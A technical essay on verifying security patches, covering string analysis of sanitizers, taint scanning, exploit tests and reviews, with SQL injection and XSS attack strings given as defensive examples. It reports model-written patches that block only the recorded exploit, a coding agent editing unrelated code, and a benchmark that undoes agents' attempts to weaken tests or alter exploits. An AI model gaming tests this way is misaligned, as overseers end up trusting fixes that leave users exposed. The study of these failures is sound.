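String analysis can check whether a sanitizer suits its sink, so the decision doesn't have to be left to a reviewer. It computes the set of strings the code can produce and compares it with the set of strings that are safe in the sink context. For a function as simple as `escapeQuotes`, the comparison gives an exact answer for inputs of every length.

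### Comparing two sets of strings

For the order lookup, the analysis has three steps:

1. Describe the output set. `escapeQuotes` writes two quotes for every quote it reads and copies everything else, so it can output any mixture of ordinary characters and pairs of quotes.
2. Describe the safe set. After `WHERE id =` the shop expects an order number, so the safe strings are those made up of digits.
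3. Look for a string that belongs to the output set but not to the safe set. If there is none, the sanitizer is adequate. Any such string is a counterexample.

Regular expressions can describe all the sets needed here:

```text
output of escapeQuotes               ([^']|'')*
safe as an order number              [0-9]+
safe between quotes, standard SQL    ([^']|'')*
safe between quotes, MySQL default   ([^'\\]|''|\\.)*
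```

The string `0 OR 1=1` is a counterexample because it is in the output set but not in the safe set. It is in the output set because it contains no quotes, and it isn't in the safe set because it contains characters other than digits. `escapeQuotes` doesn't change the string, so an attacker would send it as is.

A computer can do this without trying strings one by one. It turns each expression into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one character at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a few. Running the two automata side by side creates a combined machine that accepts exactly the strings that are in the output set but outside the safe set. A counterexample exists if that machine can reach an accepting state. Checking this is a reachability problem, like the one a taint analyzer solves, but the graph describes text instead of data flow.

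The shortest counterexample is often useless as an attack. Here it's the empty string, which only causes a syntax error. To produce a convincing example, a tool can limit the search to strings that contain a dangerous fragment, such as ` OR 1=1`.

Between quotes in standard SQL, the safe set equals the output set, so `escapeQuotes` is adequate for every input. In MySQL's default mode, a single backslash is a counterexample, because `escapeQuotes` copies it and the database then treats the closing quote as an ordinary character. If the sanitizer also doubles backslashes, its output set becomes `([^'\\]|\\\\|'')*`, which lies inside the MySQL safe set.

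The same method distinguishes other patches that a taint analyzer treats alike. The version of `escapeQuotes` that doubles only the first quote turns `''` into `'''`, which is outside the safe set for standard SQL. A program that URL-decodes its input after escaping can output a lone quote, whereas decoding first ensures that every quote is paired. For a guard, the analysis keeps only the strings that pass the check. The order-lookup guard that rejects `\W` allows strings of letters, digits and underscores, including the column name `id`.

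### Finding the sink context in a real program

A real program may build a query from pieces in several files, so a tool has to determine both the inserted text and the text around it. Minamide's 2005 PHP analyzer represented the strings a program can build as a context-free grammar, a set of rules for generating text. It turned each assignment into a grammar rule and string functions into transducers, which are automata that write output as they read input. Minamide used the grammars to find pages with invalid HTML, according to *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK* (Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues, 2011).

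The analyzer didn't record which parts of a string came from a visitor. To find injections with it, somebody had to write a regular expression for every query in the program, which Wassermann and Su considered tedious and error-prone. Their 2007 tool added labels for untrusted text. The grammar for the order lookup would look roughly like this:

```text
query    →  SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = escaped
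escaped  →  escapeQuotes(param)
param    →  any string                            [direct]
```

The tool labels text "direct" if it comes straight from a request and "indirect" if it comes from the database. It keeps these labels as it works out the effect of each string function. It then replaces the labeled text with a marker and examines what can come before the marker. If an odd number of unescaped quotes comes before it, the text lands inside a quoted value. The tool thus computes the sink context, which a sanitizer list leaves out.

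With the context known, the tool applies these rules in order:

- Text that can contain an odd number of unescaped quotes is unsafe in any query.
- Text that always lands between quotes is safe if it can't contain an unescaped quote.
- Text that can only be a number is safe.
- Text that can land outside quotes and contain a fragment such as `--` is unsafe.
- For anything else, the tool tries to show that the SQL grammar can generate the text as a single unit, and reports a flaw if it can't.

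Quote escaping in the order lookup fails because the value lands outside quotes and can contain `--`.

Wassermann and Su ran the tool on five PHP applications. It found 19 real flaws involving direct input and raised 5 false alarms, so about 21% of those reports were wrong. One real flaw was in Utopia News Pro, a news management system. The program checked a user ID against the unanchored pattern `[0-9]+`, which accepts `1'; DROP TABLE unp_user; --`, and then put the ID between quotes in a query. The tool considered only strings containing a digit, found that some had unescaped quotes, and reported the query.

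Wassermann and Su also proved that if their tool reports nothing, the program has no SQL injection flaw under their definition. A clean taint scan doesn't give that assurance. For Warp, a content management system with about 23,000 lines of code, the tool took 21 seconds and reported nothing. But the proof assumes that the tool models PHP's functions correctly, and the definition doesn't count an inserted function call such as `exit()` as an injection. Wassermann and Su also had to rewrite unsupported code by hand in two of the other applications.

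### Running the sanitizer as well

*Saner* (Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues, 2008) combines string analysis with tests of the sanitizer. The tool computes an automaton describing the strings that can reach each sink and compares it with a set of dangerous strings. If no string belongs to both, the tool accepts the sanitizer. Otherwise, it extracts the string operations between source and sink, runs them on a large collection of attack strings and checks whether any attack survives.

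This avoids setting up the whole application. A flaw that appears only after an administrator logs in is hard to reach in a running program, but the tool can execute the sanitizing code without logging in.

Five PHP applications had 139 sinks that received the output of a sanitizing function. The results were:

| Outcome | Sinks |
| --- | --- |
| Basic taint analysis found no problem | 28 |
| String analysis verified the sanitizer | 45 |
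| An attack string got through | 14 |
| No attack string got through | 52 |

The researchers checked the last 52 by hand and found them all harmless. String analysis alone would therefore have raised 66 alarms, of which 52 (79%) were false. All 45 verified sinks were in one application, MyEasyMarket. In the other four applications, string analysis verified no sanitizers beyond those the basic analysis had already cleared.

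Excluding the 28 sinks that needed no further analysis, 14 of 111 sanitized sinks (about 13%) were vulnerable. This rate is close to those in the larger studies of websites and Django applications, although Balzarotti and colleagues chose programs that contained custom sanitizers.

One of MyEasyMarket's mistakes shows why calculating the output set helps. The program deleted every character that *didn't* match this list:

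```text
A-Za-z0-9 .-@://
```

The developer meant to allow a dot, a dash and an at sign, but inside a character list, `.-@` means every character from the dot to the at sign. That range includes `<`, `=` and `>`, so an attack string with a `<script>` tag gets through. A reviewer could easily miss this, but the automaton for the output shows the problem because it accepts strings containing `<`.

The answer is only as reliable as the set of strings the analysis treats as dangerous. Saner's example set for XSS is every string that contains `<`. The `encodeURI` call in the order page's retry link never outputs `<`, so a check against that set would accept it even though the link can be attacked through its attributes. Balzarotti and colleagues acknowledge that detecting attacks through attributes requires a more complex automaton.

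### Analyzing the sanitizer alone

Sanitizers are usually short, often tens of lines, and developers know when they're writing one. Hooimeijer and colleagues argue that it's therefore worth spending extra effort on that code alone. They designed BEK, a small language that can express many sanitizers but is limited enough for exact analysis. In BEK, `escapeQuotes` would look roughly like this:

```text
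iter(c in t) {
  case(c = "'") { yield("'"); yield("'"); }
  case(true)    { yield(c); }
}
```

BEK turns the program into a transducer, determines whether any input can produce a given output, and constructs such an input if one exists. For the output `0 OR 1=1`, it would construct an identical input. No input makes this function output a single unpaired quote. A developer can then compile the analyzed program to JavaScript or C#, so the deployed code matches the analyzed code unless the compiler has a bug.

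The researchers tested seven versions of `HTMLEncode`, a function that encodes text for web pages. Four came from internal sources and three from freelancers hired for the study. They took attack strings from a public collection and asked whether each version could output them:

| Versions | Attack strings blocked in ordinary HTML | Attack strings blocked in attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six of the seven | 100% | 93.5% |
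| The other one | 100% | 100% |

Checking a version took less than 40 seconds. A score of 100% covers only the strings in the collection, so it's weaker than showing that the whole output set is safe.

BEK can also compare two sanitizers without a definition of the safe set. It took less than a second to find that Microsoft's AntiXSS library encodes single quotes while another .NET encoding function doesn't. A project could compare its own function with one from a trusted library in the same way and have a reviewer examine any differences. Some differences would be harmless, since two adequate functions can produce different text.

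The main burden was converting sanitizers from existing products to BEK by hand, which took several hours per sanitizer. BEK could express 17 of 21 filters from Internet Explorer. The other four needed to store an unlimited number of characters, which BEK doesn't allow.

### What makes the answer imprecise

When a string analyzer can't compute an output set exactly, it normally uses a larger set that includes every real output. A sanitizer that passes is still adequate, but the tool may report counterexamples that no input can produce.

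Regular expressions are easy to handle when they only describe text, but replacement can be harder. PHP allows a replacement to copy part of the match, as in this example from Wassermann and Su:

```php
preg_replace("/a([0-9]*)b/", "x\\1\\1y", "a01ba234b")
// result: x0101yx234234y
```

Each group of digits appears twice in the output. A finite automaton can't store an arbitrarily long number to check that the second copy matches the first, and a context-free grammar can't always describe the output either, so the analyzer has to approximate it.

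Loops cause a similar problem. Saner treats the result of a loop as "any string", so it would flag a sanitizer that repeatedly deletes `<script` until none remains. Its tests may not correct this false alarm, because they go through each loop only once. One deletion turns `<scr<scriptipt` into `<script`, so going by the published description, Saner would report a successful attack that the real loop prevents. The researchers say loops were rare in the sanitizing code they tested.

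Even knowing a sanitizer's exact output set isn't enough to show that the sanitizer is adequate if the sink context is unknown. For MySQL, the safe set of strings depends on the server's backslash setting, so somebody has to choose the right set. For web pages, the safe set depends on how browsers parse HTML. PBLGuestbook, one of Saner's test subjects, blocked scripts only if they had a closing tag, but browsers supply a missing closing tag. Hooimeijer and colleagues would have liked to model a browser's parser in BEK, but some functions in WebKit, Safari's browser engine, needed features that the language lacked.

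String analysis can be slow even for small programs. Wassermann and Su's analysis took about 3 hours and 39 minutes for e107, which has about 133,000 lines, and 3 hours and 14 minutes for Tiger PHP News System, which has fewer than 8,000. Tiger's forum code replaces a long series of codes with HTML tags and pictures. Each replacement can multiply the size of the grammar, so the grammar can grow exponentially with the number of replacements. Wassermann and Su removed two sections of this code to speed up the analysis.

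Analyzing sanitizers isn't always worth the effort for a project that writes its own. Three of the five false alarms in Wassermann and Su's test came from a handwritten function in Tiger that decided what to encode by looking up each character's numeric code. The analyzer had no table of those codes and couldn't determine which characters the function encoded.

### A yes-or-no answer for each kind of flaw

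The PHP analyzer TaintRadar (Rizk, Ben Hmida and Eshete, 2026) is more detailed than an ordinary sanitizer list but doesn't compute the set of outputs a sanitizer can produce. It gives every value a separate yes-or-no label for each kind of flaw. For example, it labels the output of `htmlentities` safe for XSS but not for SQL, and a value converted to an integer safe for both.

TaintRadar also examines the conditions around a value. It accepts `is_numeric($x)` inside an `if` statement, and a regular-expression check if the pattern has anchors. It wouldn't accept the unanchored check in Utopia News Pro. But it doesn't recognize checks that stop the program when validation fails, such as `if (!valid($x)) die();`, so it can raise false alarms on this common, valid style.

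In a test on 10,000 synthetic PHP programs for SQL injection and XSS, TaintRadar had a precision of 73.84%, so about one in four of its reports was false. Its recall was 85.15%, so it missed about one in seven of the flawed programs. The exact percentages need some caution because they imply an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 79%, while the paper gives 76.46%.

These figures and the false-alarm rate of 18.87% imply that roughly 10% of the programs without a report were flawed. That's lower than the rates of around 30% for clean CodeQL and Semgrep scans of GPT-4o's code, but the test sets are very different. The researchers also tuned TaintRadar on other programs from the same synthetic collection, which should make this test easier than one on unfamiliar code.

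On 19 real applications, TaintRadar rediscovered 35 of 42 known vulnerabilities and found 30 new ones, but its rules don't determine whether a sanitizer is adequate. Its list of SQL injection sanitizers includes `mysql_escape_string`, which escapes text for use between quotes. The published rule treats the result of any call to that function as safe for SQL, so a PHP version of the order lookup would pass even though the value isn't in quotes.

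### Queries that inspect the sanitizer

Some analyzers have separate rules that look for mistakes in sanitizers. These rules take much less computation than string analysis because they search for a few known errors.

CodeQL's `js/incomplete-sanitization` covers two mistakes in JavaScript's `replace`. Besides replacement of only the first match, GitHub describes code that puts a backslash before special characters but forgets the backslash itself:

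```js
s.replace(/'/g, "\\'")
```

If the input is `\'`, the result is `\\'`. The database reads the two backslashes as one ordinary backslash, so the quote ends the value.

Another CodeQL query looks for deletions that can create the text they were meant to remove. GitHub's *Module IncompleteMultiCharacterSanitizationSpecific* documents part of its code, which finds patterns that a program replaces with an empty string and imports tools for building automata. The query adds a little string analysis to an ordinary scan.

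The query `js/bad-code-sanitization` also checks where the text goes. It reports a path when a program uses `JSON.stringify` or an HTML sanitizer on text that becomes part of generated JavaScript. CodeQL's standard `code-scanning` suite includes this query and `js/incomplete-sanitization`, so a repair tool that runs the suite and rejects fixes that cause new alerts could catch some inadequate sanitizers.

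The coverage stops short of the escaping patch. This table compares three methods, assuming that the taint rule lists `escapeQuotes` as a sanitizer:

| Function and position | Taint rule | `js/incomplete-sanitization` | String analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles the first quote, between quotes | No alert | Alert | Counterexample `'''` |
| Doubles every quote, between quotes in standard SQL | No alert | No alert | Adequate |
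| Doubles every quote, between quotes in MySQL | No alert | No alert | Counterexample `\` |
| Doubles every quote, bare number | No alert | No alert | Counterexample `0 OR 1=1` |

A developer who adopts GitHub's suggested correction for the first row clears that warning, wherever the value lands in the SQL query.

### Scanning with the sanitizers switched off

An easy way to find the sanitizers that need closer analysis is to rescan the patched program with the analyzer ignoring its sanitizers and guards. A taint analyzer normally raises an alert if some path from source to sink avoids every recognized sanitizer. If the normal scan raises no alert but the alert returns in the second scan, the graph still contains a path from source to sink, and every such path goes through a recognized sanitizer or guard. Those functions or checks closed the alert, and the returned path shows where they are.

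This is how the scans would turn out for different patches to the order lookup:

| Patch | Normal scan | Sanitizers off | What to examine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escape the quotes | No alert | Alert | `escapeQuotes` in a numeric position |
| Convert the value to an integer | No alert | Alert | The conversion, which is adequate |
| Use a query parameter | No alert | No alert | Whether the query text is now fixed |
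| Hide the flow from the analyzer | No alert | No alert | Whether the value still enters the query text |
| Delete the query | No alert | No alert | Whether the page still works |

The second scan doesn't show whether a patch is good or bad, only which question the reviewer should ask.

The reviewer needs to turn off the whole list of recognized sanitizers at once. If a value passes through two of them, turning off only one lets the other keep the alert closed. With all of them off, the reviewer can list every sanitizer on the path and examine what they do together.

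In Semgrep, a team can copy the rule and delete its `pattern-sanitizers` field. In CodeQL, it can write a version of the query without barriers, but the team would also need to disable the JavaScript guards that apply to every taint query by default.

To measure how much each part of TaintRadar contributes, Rizk and colleagues counted possible SQL injection paths in seven applications, first without the sanitization analysis and then with it. Across six of the applications, the total fell from 3,186 to 1,168. In the seventh, a project management program called Collabtive, it fell from 11,312 to zero.

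Given those counts, a reviewer should run the second scan only for the source and sink of the original alert. Otherwise the scan would report every sanitized path in the program, and most of them may be safe.

The comparison could also help explain missed vulnerabilities. TaintRadar missed all five known XSS flaws in Collabtive, and its sanitization analysis removed 847 possible XSS paths from that program. If any of the five flaws are on those paths, a scan without that analysis would show which sanitizer or guard TaintRadar had treated as adequate.

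For a patch, the second scan narrows the analysis to one sink and the few functions on the path to it. String analysis is much more practical on that little code than on a whole application. If string analysis finds a counterexample such as `0 OR 1=1`, a tester can work out an input that would produce it and send that input to the running program.

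## Do exploit tests and reviewers catch what the analyzer misses?

An exploit test attacks the running program, so the analyzer's list of sanitizers has no influence on the result. A patch passes if the attack worked before it and fails after it, and if the program still answers ordinary requests correctly. These are the results for the order lookup:

| Order number sent | Original handler | Escaping patch | Parameter patch |
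| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `17` | Order 17 | Order 17 | Order 17 |
| `0 OR 1=1` | Every order | Every order | Error |

### What a valid test needs

Running the attack before the patch shows that it works at all. Suppose the tester copies `17' OR '1'='1` from a tutorial. That attack is written for queries that put the value in quotes. The original handler's query doesn't, so the attack only causes a syntax error. It would fail after any patch, including one that changes nothing.

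Testing with ordinary requests catches patches that stop the attack by breaking the program. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-written patch for a login flaw in a Go library. The library caches the results of password checks, and an attacker could forge a cached result. The patch left the password out of the cache key, which stopped the known attack. But judging by the printed code, once a user had logged in, the server would accept any password for that user. The patch passed the exploit test but failed an ordinary test that tries a wrong password after a right one.

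The test also has to distinguish a blocked attack from one that never ran. If the database doesn't start, no orders come back, and a poorly written script would count the attack as blocked. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three outcomes: reproduced, blocked and inconclusive. Timeouts and build failures are inconclusive and don't count in a patch's favor.

The shop's own handler could cause this confusion. It reads `result.rows` without checking for an error, so a failed query can crash the server. The test should request order 17 again after the attack to check that the shop is still running. The parameter patch should also add the missing error check.

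### Results on model-written patches

In *Why LLMs Fail*, 24.8% of 319 patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities succeeded. The success rate was 17% for the 30 XSS patches and zero for the 40 input validation patches.

The largest group of patches in the study, 164 (51.4%), failed both the exploit test and the functional tests. That share probably overstates how much the patches broke, because the median patch passed 99.9% of the functional tests. If a project's functional tests include the exploit test, a patch that doesn't fix the flaw automatically fails both checks. The study's figure for patches that work but remain exploitable, 10.3%, would then be too low.

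Wei and colleagues tested 13 systems on 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python programs. The best system fixed 53 (23%). Together, the systems wrote 638 patches that blocked the exploit, but 81 of those (13%) failed the functional tests.

One of their cases resembles the `git ls-remote` attack, in which Git reads a URL that starts with dashes as a command-line option. Gemini 2.5 added the `--` separator in the same places as the official fix. The same model failed when run through a general-purpose coding agent, which edited unrelated code.

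*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran each exploit in two containers, one with the original program and one with the patched version. Patches from the best of 12 models stopped 5 of 23 exploits. The study had no functional tests, so a patch that broke the program could count as a success. Eight of the 23 vulnerabilities were injection flaws, and the 12 models together fixed three of them.

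The two 2025 benchmarks tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so their repair rates are out of date. More importantly for the order lookup, these studies contain very little SQL injection:

| Study | Vulnerabilities | Injection flaws | What a patch must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Why LLMs Fail* | 64 | At least 6, all XSS | Block the exploit and pass functional tests |
| Wang and colleagues | 23 | 8, none of them SQL | Block the exploit |
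| Wei and colleagues | 230 | No breakdown by type | Block the exploit and pass functional tests |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | 101 | About 23, one of them SQL | Block every exploit found so far, pass functional tests and pass human review |

### A patch that blocks one attack

Here is a third patch for the order lookup:

```js
function isValidId(s) { return !s.includes("OR 1=1"); }

if (!isValidId(req.query.id)) return res.sendStatus(400);
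const q = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + req.query.id;
```

The patch passes testing because the exploit input `0 OR 1=1` returns an error and a request for order 17 still works. An analyzer that accepts guards with "valid" in their name also clears the alert. But a visitor can still get every order by sending `0 or 1=1`, `0 OR 2=2` or just `id`.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed exploit is "necessary, not sufficient" evidence of a fix. When they put the model DeepSeek V3 inside a coding agent, the number of exploits it stopped rose from three to six, their highest score. That score may overstate how many vulnerabilities were fixed, because the model tended to filter the input, which they note may block the exploit without removing the underlying flaw.

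Retrying can make the problem worse, as it does with an analyzer. When Wei and colleagues let models see the test results and try again, Gemini 2.5 went from 52 successful repairs to 122 after five rounds and 134 after ten. But they used the same tests to judge success, so the additional successes may include both real fixes and patches that block only the recorded exploit.

### Attacking the patched program

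The simplest remedy is to generate variants of the attack. A script can change the letter case, spacing, numbers and operators in `0 OR 1=1`. It should also try inputs that look nothing like the original, such as the column name `id` or a counterexample from string analysis. The script can check every response for orders other than the one requested, so it doesn't need a separate expected result for each input.

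Variants written in advance may miss a weakness that the patch itself introduces. P2Patch addresses this by having one agent attack the other's patch:

1. The first agent receives a description of the flaw and writes an exploit that works on the original program. For the Java cases, the description includes a taint path from CodeQL.
2. The second agent patches the program until the exploit fails.
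3. The first agent looks for a different exploit that works on the patched program.
4. If it finds one, the second agent has to block that too. The attack phase lasts at most four rounds.

A separate program, rather than either agent, runs the exploits to decide whether each agent has succeeded. It also undoes any attempt by the attacker to weaken the code under test or by the patcher to alter the exploits.

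In 41 of 101 runs, the first agent found another working exploit after the patch had blocked the original one. The system rejects only exact repeats, so some of these exploits may be the original in another encoding, and 41 is an upper bound on the number of runs that found a different attack. But even a re-encoded exploit is a good reason to reject the patch.

To test the final patches, Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote 324 attacks that neither agent could see. All worked on the original programs and failed against the official fixes. Patches that the same model wrote in one pass, without an exploit, blocked an average of 78.1% of the hidden attacks per vulnerability. The full procedure raised that to 84.7%, at an average cost of $2.09 per vulnerability instead of $0.45.

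The improvement was uneven. For the only SQL injection flaw, both methods blocked all three hidden attacks, so the extra rounds made no difference. For a code injection flaw in the Java library Commons Text, the final patch blocked only a third of the 12 hidden attacks.

Showing the model an exploit can make the patch narrower. For one flaw in the Java library Hutool, the one-pass patch blocked 80% of the hidden attacks, while the exploit-guided patch blocked only 20%. With the exploit, the model fixed the path that the exploit used, while the one-pass patch covered more of the paths in the alert. A repair tool should therefore give the model both the exploit and every path the analyzer reported.

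### Checking the query at the sink

A variant reveals a flaw only if its effect is visible in the response. If a visitor sends `17+0`, the shop returns order 17, as it would for an ordinary request. But the database has evaluated the visitor's sum, so the flaw is still there.

A test can notice this by inspecting the query itself. It intercepts each call to `pool.query`, parses the query, replaces every number and quoted string with a question mark, and compares the result with the one from an ordinary request:

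| Order number sent | Condition in the query |
| --- | --- |
| `17` | `id = ?` |
| `17+0` | `id = ? + ?` |
| `0 OR 2=2` | `id = ? OR ? = ?` |
| `id` | `id = id` |
| `exit()` | `id = exit()` |

Only the first row has the structure the programmer intended. The original handler, the escaping patch and the `isValidId` patch all let `17+0` change the query. With the parameter patch, the condition stays `id = $1` whatever the visitor sends.

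This comes much closer to the safety condition than counting orders does. Any input that changes the structure exposes the flaw, so the tester no longer has to find an attack with a visible effect. But the check still covers only the inputs somebody tries.

A live server can run a similar check on every query and block any that fail. It has no ordinary request to compare with, so it must track which part of the query came from the visitor. Su and Wassermann (2006) proposed putting markers around each input and carrying them into the query. The checker parses the marked query and blocks it unless the text between each pair of markers is a single permitted unit. If the only permitted units are finished values, as in Ray and Ligatti's definition, the checker also blocks `exit()`.

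Both versions need a parser that reads SQL exactly as the database does. If the parser treats a backslash as an ordinary character and the database treats it as an escape, the check can approve a query that contains an attack. The check can also raise false alarms, because a search page with optional filters produces several legitimate structures and some parsers represent `-5` as a minus sign applied to 5.

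The live check can stop attacks that no tester thought of, but it has to parse every query and leaves the vulnerable code in place. It is therefore useful as a second defense, but it doesn't justify accepting the escaping patch.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review a patch without a running program. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 judge patches from three models. The judges agreed with the execution tests on 76% to 81% of patches. But a judge that rejected every patch would have agreed on 77% to 81%, because that share failed the tests.

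The published figures also show how far to trust an approval. Suppose a judge accepts *a* patches, *w* patches pass the tests, and the judge and the tests disagree on *d*. The number of accepted patches that really pass is

(*a* + *w* − *d*) / 2

GPT-4.1 accepted 32 of its own patches, while 43 passed the tests, and its judgments disagreed with the test results on about 43 patches. About 16 patches were therefore both accepted and passed the tests ((32 + 43 − 43) / 2 = 16), which is about half of those accepted. Across all six combinations of judge and model, about 47% of accepted patches passed the tests, compared with 20% of all patches. The judges also rejected more than half of the patches that passed.

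These judges had an advantage over ordinary reviewers because their instructions included the official fix. However, not every patch they wrongly approved was still vulnerable, since a patch could also fail by not compiling or by breaking a feature.

In one case, the judge wrongly approved a patch to the MySQL code in Grafana, a monitoring tool, on the grounds that it prevented SQL injection. The patch contained variables with names like `escapedUser`, but it didn't compile because it called an escaping function from a package that the file didn't import.

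In a September 2026 study with planted flaws, language-model judges did better than static rules, but their accuracy was 74.9% in one setting and 55.4% in another. Because accuracy varied so much, a team should test a judge on its own code before relying on it. The team could mix the escaping patch and similar known failures into a batch of good patches and count how many of the failures the judge accepts.

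### Human reviewers

Fixes written by people for real projects can also have gaps that stay open for years. In P2Patch's benchmark, 40 of the 101 official fixes left at least one related attack working. The projects later closed 14 of these gaps, typically after about two years.

The longest-lived was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. Its 2016 fix resolved each file's path and checked that the result started with the name of the target folder:

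```text
target folder    /tmp/x/target
attack           /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f
```

The second path starts with the same characters as the first, so the check accepts it even though the file lands in a different folder. Resolving the `..` parts before calling `StartsWith` doesn't prevent this unless the folder name in the comparison also ends with a slash, which the project added in 2025. The original check looks reasonable, and a reviewer who tried only `../escape.txt` would have seen it rejected.

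As a final check, P2Patch also had two people independently review each patch without knowing which model or method had produced it. For the main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the reviewers accepted 98 patches and rejected one. Only 76 of those 98 blocked every hidden attack that the official fix blocks. The other 22 had passed the exploit tests, the functional tests and both reviews with at least one of those attacks still working.

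The reviewers' checklist covered unwanted changes, weakened security code, tampering with tests and new risks. It didn't include checking whether the patch stopped every variant of the attack, so the 22 misses don't show that reviewers can't find such gaps. The review was useful for other problems, and reviewers rejected 26 completed patches from another model, GPT-5.6-luna.

A second review can find mistakes that the first one missed. When Wei and colleagues built their benchmark, four security researchers reduced 1,000 official fixes to the lines that mattered for security, and eight senior experts then checked the results and revised 103 of them. But a second expert may also simply disagree with the first, as often happened in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment.

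It's unclear how much a reassuring function name misleads human or language-model reviewers. There is some indirect evidence for language models in research cited by Wang and colleagues, where small changes to variable names, formatting or library calls disrupted models' judgments about vulnerabilities. No comparable measurement seems to exist for people reviewing security patches. To test both kinds of reviewer, researchers could show some of each the escaping patch as written and others the same patch with `escapeQuotes` renamed to `f`, then compare how often they accept it.

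Until somebody does that, a sensible precaution is to ask reviewers to state where the value appears in the query and which input is most likely to break out of that position. A tester can then run that input, which is more reliable than either reviewer's opinion.

### An acceptance procedure

A team can combine these checks so that the cheap ones come first:

| Step | Cost | What it catches | What it misses |
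| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Normal scan | One scan with the existing setup | Paths the patch left unprotected | Inadequate sanitizers and flows the analyzer can't follow |
| 2. Functional tests | One test run, plus writing any missing tests | Deleted or broken features | Flaws that ordinary requests don't trigger |
| 3. Scan with sanitizers off | A second scan with an edited rule | Fixes that depend on a sanitizer or guard | Whether that sanitizer is adequate |
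| 4. Sanitizer check | Minutes of reading, or string analysis | Escaping that doesn't suit the sink | Database settings and later changes that the reviewer doesn't know about |
| 5. Exploit test with variants and a query check | A running copy of the program and a working attack | Remaining flaws, whatever their cause | Inputs and paths that nobody tries |
| 6. Final review | Time from somebody who didn't write the patch | New risks, unwanted changes and sanitizer annotations that need approval | Gaps that look correct in the code |

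Step 5 usually takes the most time. Wei and colleagues allowed up to two hours to get each exploit working. They succeeded for 192 of the 442 vulnerabilities that had a public exploit, but only 38 of the 558 that didn't. If a team can't run an attack, it can still accept a patch on the other evidence, but it should record that nobody has tested the fix against one.

The escaping patch passes steps 1 and 2, but the alert returns in step 3. In step 4, the reviewer sees that the value is an unquoted number and notes `0 OR 1=1` as an input to try, which is enough to reject the patch. It's still worth running the input in step 5, which takes only minutes once the attack is known, and keeping the test for later versions.

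Suppose the developer then submits the parameter patch. It passes the first two steps, and no alert returns in step 3. Step 4 has no sanitizer to examine, so the reviewer instead confirms that the query text is now constant. In step 5, `17+0` and the other variants leave the query's structure unchanged, but the shop stops responding after the first failed query. The developer adds the missing error check, runs the tests again and sends the patch to the final reviewer.
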